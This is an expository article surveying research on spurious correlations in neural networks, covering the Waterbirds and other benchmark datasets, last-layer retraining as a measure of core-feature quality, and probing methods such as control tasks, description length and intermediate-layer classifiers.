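# What determines how well a neural network learns core features under strong spurious correlations

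## Core features, spurious features and the question of quality

A spurious correlation is a pattern in the training data that links the label to a property of the input that is irrelevant to the label's meaning. *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) collects several examples. Most photographs labelled "butterfly" in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, also show flowers. Networks meant to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays have relied on metal tokens that particular hospitals leave in the picture. A network that relies on such a cue scores well on data similar to its training data but fails when the cue doesn't match the label.

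A network that answers based on the flowers may still describe the insect well in its internal activations. How well a network represents the property it should have used, and what affects this, is a separate question from how it answers. Most of the founding experiments on this question date from 2020 to 2024.

### The Waterbirds task

Much of this work uses the Waterbirds dataset, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for the purpose in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto scenes from another, using oceans and lakes for water and bamboo and broadleaf forest for land. The classifier has to label each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background.

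The type of bird is the core feature, the property that determines the label and stays predictive when the correlation breaks. The background is the spurious feature, which predicts the label in the training data but not in general. A group is all the examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature, so the Waterbirds dataset has four groups. The minority groups are waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, which break the usual pairing of label and background.

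*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) defines core and spurious features formally. In its setup, every example has a class label y and a second label b for the spurious feature. The core part of the input depends only on y, and the spurious part only on b. The two labels tend to agree in training but are independent at test time. The core feature is fully informative about y but harder to learn than the spurious feature, which is an imperfect predictor. The correlation strength λ is the share of training examples in which y and b agree. In a balanced two-class problem, λ = 0.5 means no correlation, and λ = 1 means that the training set has no minority examples. Waterbirds has λ = 0.95.

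| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Classifier that reads only the background | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | right | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water (minority) | 184 | 3.8% | wrong | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land (minority) | 56 | 1.2% | wrong | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | right | 642 |

A classifier that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever it detects water gets 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, or 95.0%. It gets every image in both minority groups wrong, except any whose background it misjudges. Average accuracy hides this failure, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, the lowest test accuracy over all groups.

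The test counts in the table come from *Mind the GAP* (2024). Sagawa and colleagues split each bird type evenly between the two backgrounds in the test set, because at training proportions the test set would have held only about 64 waterbirds on land. The background-only classifier would score 50% on this test set. To get an average that reflects the training distribution, they weight each group's test accuracy by its share of the training set, which raises the classifier's score back to 95%.

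Ordinary training gives a network little reason to do better. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over all training examples, and that average is a sum of group losses weighted by group size. Waterbirds on land have a weight of 0.012. Getting all of them right instead of none would raise average accuracy by 1.2 percentage points. (Group DRO, the best-known alternative, minimizes the loss of the worst-performing group instead.)

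Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, with ERM on this data. After one pass through the training set, it scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst group, which is close to what the background alone would give. After 300 passes, it had fitted every training image, including the 56 waterbirds on land, and scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. The averages differ by 3.5 points and the worst-group scores by more than 53, but neither score measures what the network had learned about birds at either stage.

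### Using a feature and representing it

An image classifier has two parts. The feature extractor turns an image into a vector of activations, called the representation, and the last layer computes a weighted sum of those activations for each class. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko et al., 2022) traces worst-group performance to how well the extractor represents the core feature and how much weight the last layer gives it. The extractor can represent the core feature well even if the last layer gives it too little weight, and the reverse is also possible.

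*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy model in which the difference is easy to compute. The representation has two coordinates. The core coordinate is near +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with noise of standard deviation 0.1, so its sign alone gives the label with almost no errors. The spurious coordinate is near +5 or −5, and its sign matches the label in 90% of training examples.

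Suppose the last layer weights both coordinates equally. A minority example from the positive class has a core coordinate near 1 and a spurious coordinate near −5, so the sum is about −4 and the network misclassifies it. The same happens to every minority example, although the core coordinate is nearly perfect. A weight of 1 on the core coordinate and 0 on the spurious one would classify all of them correctly.

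Training can settle on the bad weights because a cue on a larger scale needs a smaller weight. A weight of 0.2 on the spurious coordinate produces the same score as a weight of 1 on the core coordinate. Logistic regression on separable data tends toward the separating weights with the smallest squared norm, so it favors the spurious coordinate, even though that coordinate gets 10% of the examples wrong. Holstege and colleagues add a realistic complication, many coordinates that contain only noise, and the fitted classifier uses the noise to memorize those exceptions. When they first rescaled the data to have equal variance in every direction ("whitening"), and there were fewer noise coordinates than training examples, the same regression used the core information already in the data and reached nearly perfect worst-group accuracy.

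If the core coordinate is noisy instead, with noise of standard deviation 2, its sign matches the label only about 69% of the time. No choice of weights can beat that on data with equal groups, because the spurious coordinate carries no information about the label there. Without the core coordinate, the maximum accuracy falls to 50%. Yet with equal weights on both coordinates, the classifier misclassifies nearly every minority example whether the core coordinate is clean or noisy, so worst-group accuracy can't distinguish the two cases.

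The distinction matters because the two cases need different repairs. If the core feature is present but underweighted, it is enough to keep the extractor and fit a new last layer on data with equal groups (last-layer retraining). This is a logistic regression, so it takes little data and computing time. If the core feature is poorly represented or absent, a new last layer is limited by the information the extractor provides. Further improvement then requires changing the extractor, through different training data, starting weights or training procedures. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) state in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that the method depends on ERM having learned both features but relied too much on the spurious one. Holstege and colleagues, writing in September 2026, still describe last-layer remedies as remarkably effective but sometimes insufficient.

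On Waterbirds, the network mostly learns to recognize the bird but gives it too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with ERM on a version of the data with 95% correlation, and it scored 73.8% on the worst group. The same network reached 93.7% worst-group accuracy when tested on birds against a plain grey background. A network trained only on birds against grey scored 95.5%, so the spurious correlation had barely reduced the first network's ability to recognize birds. They also found that the network's class scores for a composite image were close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, which means the background's contribution can outweigh the bird's. However, the network started from ImageNet weights, and the experiment doesn't separate the bird features it already had from those it learned on Waterbirds.

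The opposite case is harder to establish. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) joined handwritten digits from MNIST to small photographs from CIFAR-10, with both halves predicting the label. Several standard networks reached 100% accuracy from the digit alone. Shuffling the photographs didn't change their outputs, even though one of the architectures could reach 95.4% on the photographs by themselves. The networks may still have learned something about the photographs, because the test measures only outputs, and a representation can contain a feature that doesn't affect them. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) reports some evidence of loss on a ten-class version of these images, where training appeared to impede the learning of the complex feature and even to erase useful random features that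 the network had at the start. The paper presents this as a potential effect, and the result differs greatly from Waterbirds, where bird recognition stayed nearly intact.

### The other datasets

Six more datasets recur in the literature. The counts below are those that Izmailov and colleagues give.

| Dataset | Core feature | Spurious feature | Training examples per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA hair color (celebrity portraits) | Blond or non-blond hair | Gender | Non-blond women 71,629; non-blond men 66,874; blond women 22,880; blond men 1,387 |
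| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | Whether the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither | A negation word such as "never" in the second sentence | Contradiction: 57,498 without negation, 11,158 with. Entailment: 67,376 and 1,521. Neutral: 66,630 and 1,992 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | Whether the comment is toxic | Mention of a gender, religion or other identity | Non-toxic: 148,186 without a mention, 90,337 with. Toxic: 12,731 and 17,784 |
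| WILDS-FMOW (satellite images) | Building type or land use, 62 classes | World region | Europe 34,816; Americas 20,973; Asia 17,809; Oceania 1,641; Africa 1,582 |
| CXR-14 (chest X-rays) | Signs of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung | A chest drain, which is a treatment for it | Unknown. Validation set: 10,714 without pneumothorax; 204 with it and no drain; 300 with it and a drain |
| Dominoes (two images joined) | The harder lower image: a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck | The easy upper image: a handwritten 0 or 1 | Set by the experimenter |

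These correlations differ in kind, so results from one dataset don't necessarily carry over to another. In CelebA, only 2% of the men and 24% of the women are blond, so gender alone never justifies predicting "blond". It can only make a network less likely to predict "blond" for a man. The correlation in CivilComments is weaker still, with about 16% of the comments that mention an identity being toxic, against 8% of the rest. Hill and colleagues add that CivilComments has two versions, one of which keeps the identity categories separate, so scores from different papers may not be comparable. They also note that some Waterbirds labels are known to be wrong.

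The satellite and X-ray data fit the definitions least well. FMOW groups images by region, regardless of label, and the goal is good accuracy in every region, including those with few images. Its test images also come from later years than its training images, so a low score may reflect the passage of time as well as the region. Izmailov and colleagues know of no CXR-14 images that show a drain but no pneumothorax (collapsed lung). Relying on the drain therefore needn't reduce accuracy except on images of a pneumothorax with no drain in view, and the main test is whether a network recognizes the disease in those images. Because so few images show the disease, the paper scores this dataset by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive image ranks above a randomly chosen negative one.

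Dominoes gives the experimenter the most control. Kirichenko and colleagues adapted the design from Shah and colleagues. They set the correlation at 95%, 99% or 100% and varied the difficulty of the lower image but kept the upper image the same.

### What could decide the quality

The training objective is an obvious candidate, since group DRO and related methods are designed to prevent failures on minority groups and might do so by producing better representations. Pretraining could also matter, because a network trained on millions of photographs may already recognize birds before it is trained on Waterbirds. Other candidates are architecture, model size, regularization, data augmentation and the length of training. The data could matter too. A stronger correlation leaves fewer minority examples to learn from, and a very easy spurious feature may remove the training signal for a hard core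 feature. The core feature may also be noisy, as in the toy model with the spoiled coordinate, so that it predicts the label less reliably than the spurious feature does.

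## How core-feature quality is measured

Testing any of these candidates requires a score that depends on the representation and not on the original last-layer weights. This score is usually worst-group accuracy after retraining the last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues introduced the procedure in 2022 as deep feature reweighting (DFR), mainly to repair biased classifiers. Later that year, Izmailov and colleagues used it to compare representations.

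### Last-layer retraining step by step

The trained classifier is m = h ∘ e, where e is the feature extractor and h is the last layer, or head. Last-layer retraining freezes e and replaces h with a newly fitted linear classifier l, giving the network l ∘ e. The steps below are for Waterbirds, with a ResNet-50 that outputs 2,048 activations per image.

1. Run the validation images, which played no part in training e, through the extractor. Store each e(x) with its label, and rescale every activation to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
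2. Equalize the groups. Keep all of the smallest group and draw a random sample of the same size from each of the others. The validation set has 467 landbirds on land, 466 landbirds on water and 133 waterbirds on each background, so the balanced subset has 4 × 133 = 532 images. The background no longer helps to predict the label.
3. Fit a logistic regression from activations to labels, with an ℓ1 penalty (a cost proportional to the sum of the absolute weights). The penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero, which helps when there are about four times as many activations as images. To set its strength, fit on half of the validation data, pick the value with the best worst-group accuracy on the other half, and refit on all of it.
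4. Repeat the fit ten times on different random balanced subsets and average the weights.
5. Report the worst-group accuracy of l ∘ e on the test set.

Using a penalty and averaging several fits each change the score by several points, so two laboratories could report noticeably different quality for the same extractor. Kirichenko and colleagues got 92.9% on Waterbirds with the penalty and 87.7% without it. On CelebA, a single fit gave about 85%, and averaging three gave 88.6%.

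Fitting the new head on held-out data matters even more. When they fitted it on a balanced subset of the training images instead, the score fell from 92.9% to 90.2% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 80.7% on CelebA, although the extractor hadn't changed. They attribute the drop to the extractor having already fitted the minority images in its training set. Its activations for those images therefore differ from those for new images of the same kind, and a head fitted on the training images works less well on new ones.

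The result also depends on how the groups are defined. On CivilComments, Kirichenko and colleagues report 70.1% after retraining and Izmailov and colleagues report 78.8%, both with the language model BERT. Much of the gap probably comes from the two versions of the dataset, since Kirichenko's team takes the lowest score over 16 overlapping groups and Izmailov's team takes it over four.

### Reading the spurious attribute

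The same kind of classifier can also measure how well the representation encodes the spurious feature. Izmailov and colleagues keep the extractor fixed and train a linear classifier to predict the spurious attribute s, such as the background, instead of the label y. They again report the lowest accuracy over the groups. In a balanced subset, bird type and background are independent, so the classifier can't use the bird to predict the background.

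This companion score helps show how a change in training affected the network. A method might improve worst-group accuracy by making the background harder to read, which would lower the score for s, or by making the bird easier to read, which would raise the retrained score for y. It might also improve accuracy by changing only the last layer, which would leave both scores unchanged.

Izmailov and colleagues found that training on correlated data did not consistently make the spurious feature easier to decode. On CelebA, gender became harder to decode from many networks as they trained on hair color. There was no consistent trend on Waterbirds or the satellite images.

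The probe can also test explanations for why a training method lowers core-feature quality. Random erasing, a data augmentation that covers random rectangles of each image, lowered it on Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues suspected that the rectangles hide the small bird more completely than the background, and so push the network to rely more on the background. The probe did predict the background slightly more accurately after random erasing (91.8%) than without augmentation (91.4%). But the figure without augmentation varied by 0.5 points across three runs, so this is weak support.

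A high score for s doesn't mean that the network relies on the background. The original head may give those activations almost no weight.

### Removing the spurious feature from the input

The core-only test leaves the network unchanged, including its original head, and edits the images instead. The grey-background experiment on Waterbirds is one example. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on each of four training sets and tested each network on both ordinary and grey-background images.

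| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary images | Worst-group accuracy, birds over grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% correlation | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% correlation | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% correlation (no minority images) | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds over grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

As the correlation rises from 50% to 100%, worst-group accuracy on ordinary images falls by 53.5 points. On grey images it stays within a single point, and the order isn't even consistent, since the network trained at 100% scores slightly higher than the one trained at 95%. Kirichenko and colleagues give no error bars here, so differences of this size mean little. (On grey images only two groups remain, one per bird type, so the worst-group score is the lower of the two class accuracies.)

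The 100% row is the most striking. It had no minority images, so the background predicted the label as well as the bird did. The network learned to depend heavily on the background, yet it could still distinguish the birds once the background was removed.

A low worst-group accuracy does not prove that a network has learned a spurious correlation. The network in the bottom row trained on birds over grey backgrounds, so it could not have learned the correlation, but on real backgrounds it did about as badly as the network trained at 95%. Unfamiliar backgrounds may be enough to cause errors.

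Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task, making the background the core feature and the bird the spurious one. At 95% correlation, the network scored 77.4% on ordinary images and 93.1% on backgrounds without birds. At 100% correlation, it scored 36.1% and 92.7%. The pattern is nearly the same as in the original task, so it doesn't depend on backgrounds being easier for networks to learn than birds.

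All of these networks started from ImageNet weights, which probably gave them much of their ability to recognize birds. Izmailov and colleagues reached 88.2% on Waterbirds by retraining only the last layer of a network that had been trained on ImageNet alone.

Blanking part of an input can also give misleading results, because the network may not treat the blank as neutral. In Dominoes, the core-only test replaces the upper digit, a 0 or 1, with black. A 1 usually has fewer white pixels than a 0, so a network that relies on the upper image may treat black as a 1 and favor the class paired with 1 for every input, however well it represents the lower image.

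The same could happen with grey on Waterbirds. Since the network's class scores are roughly the sum of a bird part and a background part, a grey that resembled water would shift every image toward "waterbird" by about the same amount. Some landbirds would then be misclassified, and the test would understate how well the network recognizes birds. The high scores in the table suggest that any such shift was small. Last-layer retraining avoids the problem because it uses the network's representations of unedited images.

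### What a rise after retraining shows

When retraining the head on balanced data raises worst-group accuracy, the extractor must already have provided information about the core feature that the old head used badly. Accuracy after retraining is a better measure of the representation's quality than the size of the rise, which depends on how bad the old head was. Kirichenko and colleagues trained one Waterbirds network with ten times their usual weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Retraining raised its worst-group accuracy by 64 points, from 24.1% to 88.0%. Their standard network gained only 18 points, from 74.9% to 92.9%, but its representation was better.

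That score counts only information that a linear classifier can extract, and it depends on whether the few hundred held-out images are enough to find the right weights. A low score may mean that the core feature is missing, or present in a form the classifier can't use. A high score doesn't show that the network learned the feature from the correlated data, because it may have come from pretraining. Researchers need baselines and stricter probes to distinguish these possibilities.

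An alternative explanation that is easier to check is that the held-out images taught the network the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained every layer from scratch on the balanced validation data and got 35.6% on Waterbirds, so those images alone couldn't have taught it. The same experiment gave 77.8% on CelebA. Hair color is evidently learnable from a small balanced set, so the 88.3% from last-layer retraining on CelebA is weaker evidence that the original network had already learned it.

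### Separating the held-out data from the features

Unlike the old head, the new one is trained on examples the extractor has not seen, and these usually have better group balance. In 2025, Hill and colleagues investigated which of these differences produces the gain. Two of them had reported in 2023 that retraining helped even when the held-out set was as imbalanced as the training set, which suggested that unseen examples help on their own.

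Their first explanation relied on neural collapse, in which the activations for each class move toward the class average during training. Majority groups dominate that average, so collapse could bias the original head. Held-out examples would remain spread out, so gradient descent on them could find a better boundary, the one with the widest margin between the classes.

Hill and colleagues found evidence against this. The ratio of the spread of activations within classes to the spread between classes didn't approach zero, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps. The new head had not reached the widest-margin boundary after ten times the usual steps. A group's margin in the held-out set also correlated only weakly with its test accuracy, below 0.3 for every Waterbirds group.

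They then varied the group ratio, which is the size of the minority groups divided by the size of the majority groups. They set it to values from 0.05 to 1, separately for the training set and the held-out set, while keeping the amount of data in each stage constant. For a fair comparison, they trained the ordinary ERM networks on the held-out examples as well.

Retraining significantly improved worst-group accuracy only when the held-out set had a higher group ratio than the training set, and reduced it when the ratio was lower. Hill and colleagues found the same pattern on Waterbirds and CelebA with a small transformer, Swin-Tiny. On the four standard benchmarks, retraining on equally imbalanced data without any balancing left worst-group accuracy about the same or lowered it.

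This explains the 2023 result. The Waterbirds gain came from retraining on half of the validation set, in which each bird type is split almost evenly between the two backgrounds. On CelebA and CivilComments, the original networks were trained with a form of class balancing that harms ERM, so retraining was compared with a weak baseline.

The score after retraining the head depends on both the feature extractor and the held-out set used to fit the head. The same frozen features can score well or poorly depending on how balanced that set is. A fair comparison of two extractors therefore requires the same held-out data and the same fitting method. If retraining on imbalanced data doesn't improve the score, that is no evidence that the core feature is missing.

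Hill and colleagues also report a case where the features were much better than the original scores suggested. ERM on CelebA did very poorly when they gave the rarer class a larger weight in the loss. Class-balanced retraining of the last layer brought the network back to within one standard deviation of their best class-balanced ERM network. The poor score had come mostly from the last layer, and the extractor had kept the information about hair color.

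But equal group sizes don't always give the highest score. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the held-out groups approached equal size, and Hill and colleagues cite other work from 2025 that found the best mix for this dataset overrepresents the majority groups. The standard procedure may therefore underestimate core-feature quality on MultiNLI. Hill and colleagues' absolute scores also aren't directly comparable with those of Kirichenko and colleagues, because Hill and colleagues fitted the new head by plain gradient descent with no regularization penalty.

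### Chest X-rays and satellite images

The groups can't be balanced on CXR-14 because it has no known images of healthy patients with a chest drain. Balancing them would also be the wrong goal, since relying on the drain doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy on the other groups. Izmailov and colleagues got their best results by fitting the new head on all the validation data without balancing.

Retraining the head raised the worst-group AUC of their ERM network only from 68.8% to 71.6%. They suggest that the original head already weighted the features correctly. But about 60% of the diseased validation images (300 of 504) show a drain, so retraining can still favor a head that relies on drains. The small rise fits either explanation, and the score measures core-feature quality less directly than it does on Waterbirds. The spurious-attribute probe doesn't help either, because drain labels exist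 only for patients with the disease.

For the satellite images, balancing means using the same number from each region. Oceania is the smallest group in the validation set, with 693 images, so the balanced set has 5 × 693 = 3,465 images across 62 classes, or about 56 per class. Balancing is meant to stop the head from favoring well-represented regions, but the head may still use the region as a clue.

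Retraining the head on validation data raised worst-region accuracy from 31.4% to 41.6%, but part of that gain comes from adapting to newer images, since the validation and test images both come from later years than the training images. Izmailov and colleagues saw a sign of this in their best group DRO networks, which retraining improved only on the satellite data. Retraining the head on held-out images from the training years would separate the gain due to newer images from the gain related to regions.

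## When a core feature counts as learned at all

Whether a retrained score of 84% is evidence that a network learned the core feature depends on what the same procedure would have given without the training. In an invented two-class task, guessing gets 50% in every group. A new last layer fitted to a pretrained network's activations gets 80% on the worst group before the network is trained on any of the task's images, and 84% after it is trained on correlated data. A copy of the network trained on images with only the core feature gets 95%, and the same architecture with random weights gets 60%.

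| Criterion | Comparison (invented numbers) | Learned? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable above chance | 84 against 50 | Yes | Whether any training was necessary |
| More readable than in the untrained network | 84 against 60 | Yes | Whether pretraining or the task's own data provided the feature |
| More readable than in the pretrained network before fine-tuning | 84 against 80 | Barely | How much more there was to learn |
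| As readable as after core-only training | 84 against 95 | No | What caused the shortfall |
| Readable from few examples | Needs scores at several sample sizes | Unknown | Whether the network's own last layer uses the feature |
| Used in the prediction | Needs edited inputs | Unknown | Whether an unused feature is present |

The right criterion depends on the question. We can use the 84% to decide whether a new last layer will be accurate enough without knowing where that accuracy came from, but to find out what training on correlated data did to the representation, we mainly need to compare it with the 80%.

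The comparisons with the pretrained network and with the ceiling combine into one number, the share of the available gain that training achieved:

(after − before) / (ceiling − before) = (84 − 80) / (95 − 80) = 4/15, or about 27%.

If the network had started from random weights and reached the same 84%, the share would be 24/35, or about 69%. A negative share would mean training had made the feature less readable. The measure is unstable when the starting point is close to the ceiling. In the example, a one-point error in the final score moves the share by about 7 points, but if the pretrained network had scored 93%, the same error would move it by 50 points.

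### Real baselines and ceilings

Untrained networks can score surprisingly well because random layers scramble their input without destroying most of the information in it. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, compared the language model ELMo with a version whose weights above the word embeddings they had replaced with random ones. A probe fitted to the frozen activations identified the grammatical relation between two words with 94.0% accuracy from the trained model and 90.3% from the random one. (The random version kept its trained word embeddings, so it wasn't fully untrained.)

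*Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) reports how accurately a linear probe detected a spurious feature in BERT before and after training. The feature was whether the second sentence of a pair is a subsequence of the first, and chance accuracy was 50%. The probe reached 64.9% with random weights, 80.9% after pretraining and 91.3% after fine-tuning on the sentence-pair task. The fine-tuned network scored 41 points above chance, but fine-tuning added only about 10 of those points.

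The ceiling used to judge a network trained on correlated data needs the same care. A network trained on core-only images may do badly on ordinary ones, as with Kirichenko and colleagues' birds on grey backgrounds. A lower ceiling makes the network trained on correlated data look better than it is. One alternative is to keep the spurious feature in the training images but remove its correlation with the label. The network then trains on normal images, and the spurious feature doesn't help it predict the label.

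### Probe capacity and control tasks

A powerful probe may compute the core feature itself, so its success does not prove that the network being probed has learned the feature. For example, a large enough network trained on raw pixels will recognize the bird in an image, even though raw pixels are not a learned representation.

A linear probe has the opposite weakness, because it can miss a feature that the activations encode. Suppose two activations each take the value +1 or −1, and the core feature is present exactly when their signs match. A linear probe can't separate the classes, but a probe with one hidden layer could. This limitation is acceptable at the network's final representation, because the last layer is linear and couldn't use the feature in that form either. It matters more at an earlier layer, since later layers may still convert the feature into a linear form.

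To check how much of a score comes from the probe itself, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorizing each word's tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

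On ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was barely more accurate on the real task but far better at memorizing the random tags. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real task by a tenth of a point. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain such probes, didn't reliably help. Even the linear probe learned most of the random tags, so using a linear probe reduces memorization but doesn't eliminate it.

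A similar control for Waterbirds could give each bird species a random label. If a probe learned those labels as easily as the real ones, it might be memorizing species, and its score would then be weak evidence that the network distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds.

Control tasks have drawn criticism too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best solution to a control task is pure memorization, so the task may be trivial and unlike natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This gap, called selectivity, ranked it as the worst probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can explain success on random tags, since any fixed set of tags is easy to learn from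 a representation that identifies each word very clearly.

Researchers still use these controls, and some now design them to test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes language models at successive positions in a chain of reasoning, where position alone partly predicts the label. One of its controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which leaves position as the only useful clue. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUC in one model and 0.263 in another. The equivalent test for spurious correlations would shuffle the bird labels among images with the same background, so any remaining accuracy would come from the background.

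### Description length

Accuracy doesn't distinguish a feature that a probe can find from 50 examples from one that takes 5,000. Voita and Titov's measure does. It asks how many bits it would take to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In their online code, sender and receiver train the same probe as the labels arrive:

1. Send the first block of labels without any prediction, at log₂K bits each for K classes.
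2. Train the probe on everything sent so far.
3. Use its predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂p bits, so confident correct predictions are cheap.
4. Repeat until all the labels have arrived.

With S blocks, t₁ labels in the first block and pᵢ for the probe trained on the first i blocks, the total length is

L = t₁ log₂K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i+1 | activations in block i+1), summed over i = 1 to S − 1.

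In an invented example with 400 two-class labels, encoding the first 100 labels takes 100 bits. If the probe then assigns a probability of 0.8 to each correct label in the next 100, those take 32 bits, and if it assigns 0.9 for the last 200, those take 30, for a total of about 163 bits. With a feature that is harder to find, the probe might assign 0.6 in the second block and the same 0.9 at the end, for a total of about 204 bits. The second total is higher because that probe needed more data to reach the same 0.9.

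Measuring a probe by code length instead of accuracy can reverse a conclusion. At ELMo's word-embedding layer, Voita and Titov's probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the random tags took 302 kilobits to encode, compared with 173 for the real ones. Across ten probe settings at that layer, the random tags had higher accuracy in eight but never had a shorter code length.

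Description length can also help predict which of two features a network will use. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, trained small networks on sequences of ten numbers, where the spurious feature was whether the sequence contained a 2. One core feature was whether it contained a 1, which took 0.29 kilobits to encode, slightly less than the spurious feature's 0.36. With that core feature, the network stopped relying on the spurious one when only 0.1% of training examples contained a 2 without a 1. Another core feature, whether the first and last numbers match, took 398 kilobits, and the network kept relying on the 2 even when a large share of the examples contradicted it.

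Lovering and colleagues report statistically significant correlations of the same kind for pretrained language models. But they let the whole classifier train when measuring description length, so their figures measure how easily a network can learn a feature, not quite how readable the feature is in a frozen representation. The measure can also be noisy. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) repeated the measurement with five random seeds and found one ratio of spurious to core description length of 2.06 ± 0.42.

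### Reading earlier layers

Each layer computes its output from the layer before, so an earlier layer contains at least as much information about the bird as the final representation, though often in a form that a linear probe can't decode. If a probe does better on an earlier layer, the later layers have discarded part of the core feature or made it harder to extract.

Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, pooled the activations of every layer of a ResNet-50. They fitted a classifier on group-balanced data with a penalty that favors using few features, then retrained a last layer on the highest-scoring features. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, instead fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer and kept the best layer before the last. They did this once with balanced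 held-out data and once with only the original training data.

| Study and data for the new classifier | Dataset | Worst-group accuracy, last layer | Worst-group accuracy, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hameed and colleagues, balanced held-out data | CelebA | 86.0% | 88.6% |
| | HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 67.3% | 69.7% |
| | Waterbirds | 92.8% | 90.9% |
| Uselis and Oh, balanced held-out data | CelebA | 88.6% | 89.7% |
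| | MultiCelebA (several spurious attributes) | 76.4% | 79.6% |
| | Waterbirds | 92.9% | 93.0% |
| Uselis and Oh, original training data | CelebA | 56.0% | 82.0% |
| | MultiCelebA | 20.8% | 46.0% |
| | Waterbirds | 79.4% | 87.1% |

With balanced held-out data, using only the last layer loses little accuracy. Using other layers adds at most 3.2 points, and it adds nothing on Waterbirds. Adding all the layers reduced accuracy on Waterbirds by 1.9 points, several times the reported spread across seeds, perhaps because the classifier had many more activations to choose from but no more images. The gain on HAM10000 is within the spread. Hameed and colleagues also found that most of the selected features came from deep layers. When they selected features on imbalanced data, more came from early layers, which they attribute to strong spurious features there.

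The gains are much larger when the new classifier learns from the original training images. Uselis and Oh found a related pattern with 3% or less of the balanced data, where an earlier layer beat the last by 5.7 points on Waterbirds, 3.4 on CelebA and 27.0 on MultiCelebA. So even when the last layer contains nearly as much core information as an earlier one, a linear classifier can need far more suitable data to find it there. On CelebA and MultiCelebA, new minority images were also further from training images of the same group in the final representation than in earlier ones. This fits the earlier finding that extractors represent the minority images they trained on differently from new ones.

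These results depend on choosing a layer, and Uselis and Oh used held-out data with group labels to choose it, even in the experiments that fitted classifiers on training data. Elsewhere they chose the layer using the test images to estimate an upper limit, and the MultiCelebA gain was 6.3 points instead of 3.2. Their largest gain with plentiful balanced data, 16.8 points on colored handwritten digits, was also measured this way. A vision transformer gained only 1.1 points on the same digits.

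### Does the retrained classifier use the core feature?

A probe may be able to read a feature from a network's representations even when the network does not use that feature to make predictions. Mendelson and Belinkov tested methods that train a weak model on the shortcut and then reduce the shortcut's influence on the main model. One such method made the network rely less on the subsequence cue, raising accuracy from 6.5% to 57.6% on sentence pairs designed to make that cue misleading. Yet the accuracy of a probe for the cue also rose, from 91.3% to 95.1%.

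Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, asked whether last-layer retraining produces a classifier that relies on core features. They used Waterbirds and ISIC, a collection of skin photographs. In the ISIC training set, colored patches appear beside the lesion in 46% of the benign images and in none of the malignant ones. To test how the classifier handles malignant lesions with patches, they pasted patches onto malignant images in the validation and test sets.

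| ISIC test group | Original network | After last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch pasted in | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8% on the group that was worst before retraining. After retraining, another group had the lowest accuracy, at 77.7%, so worst-group accuracy rose by 13 points rather than 21.

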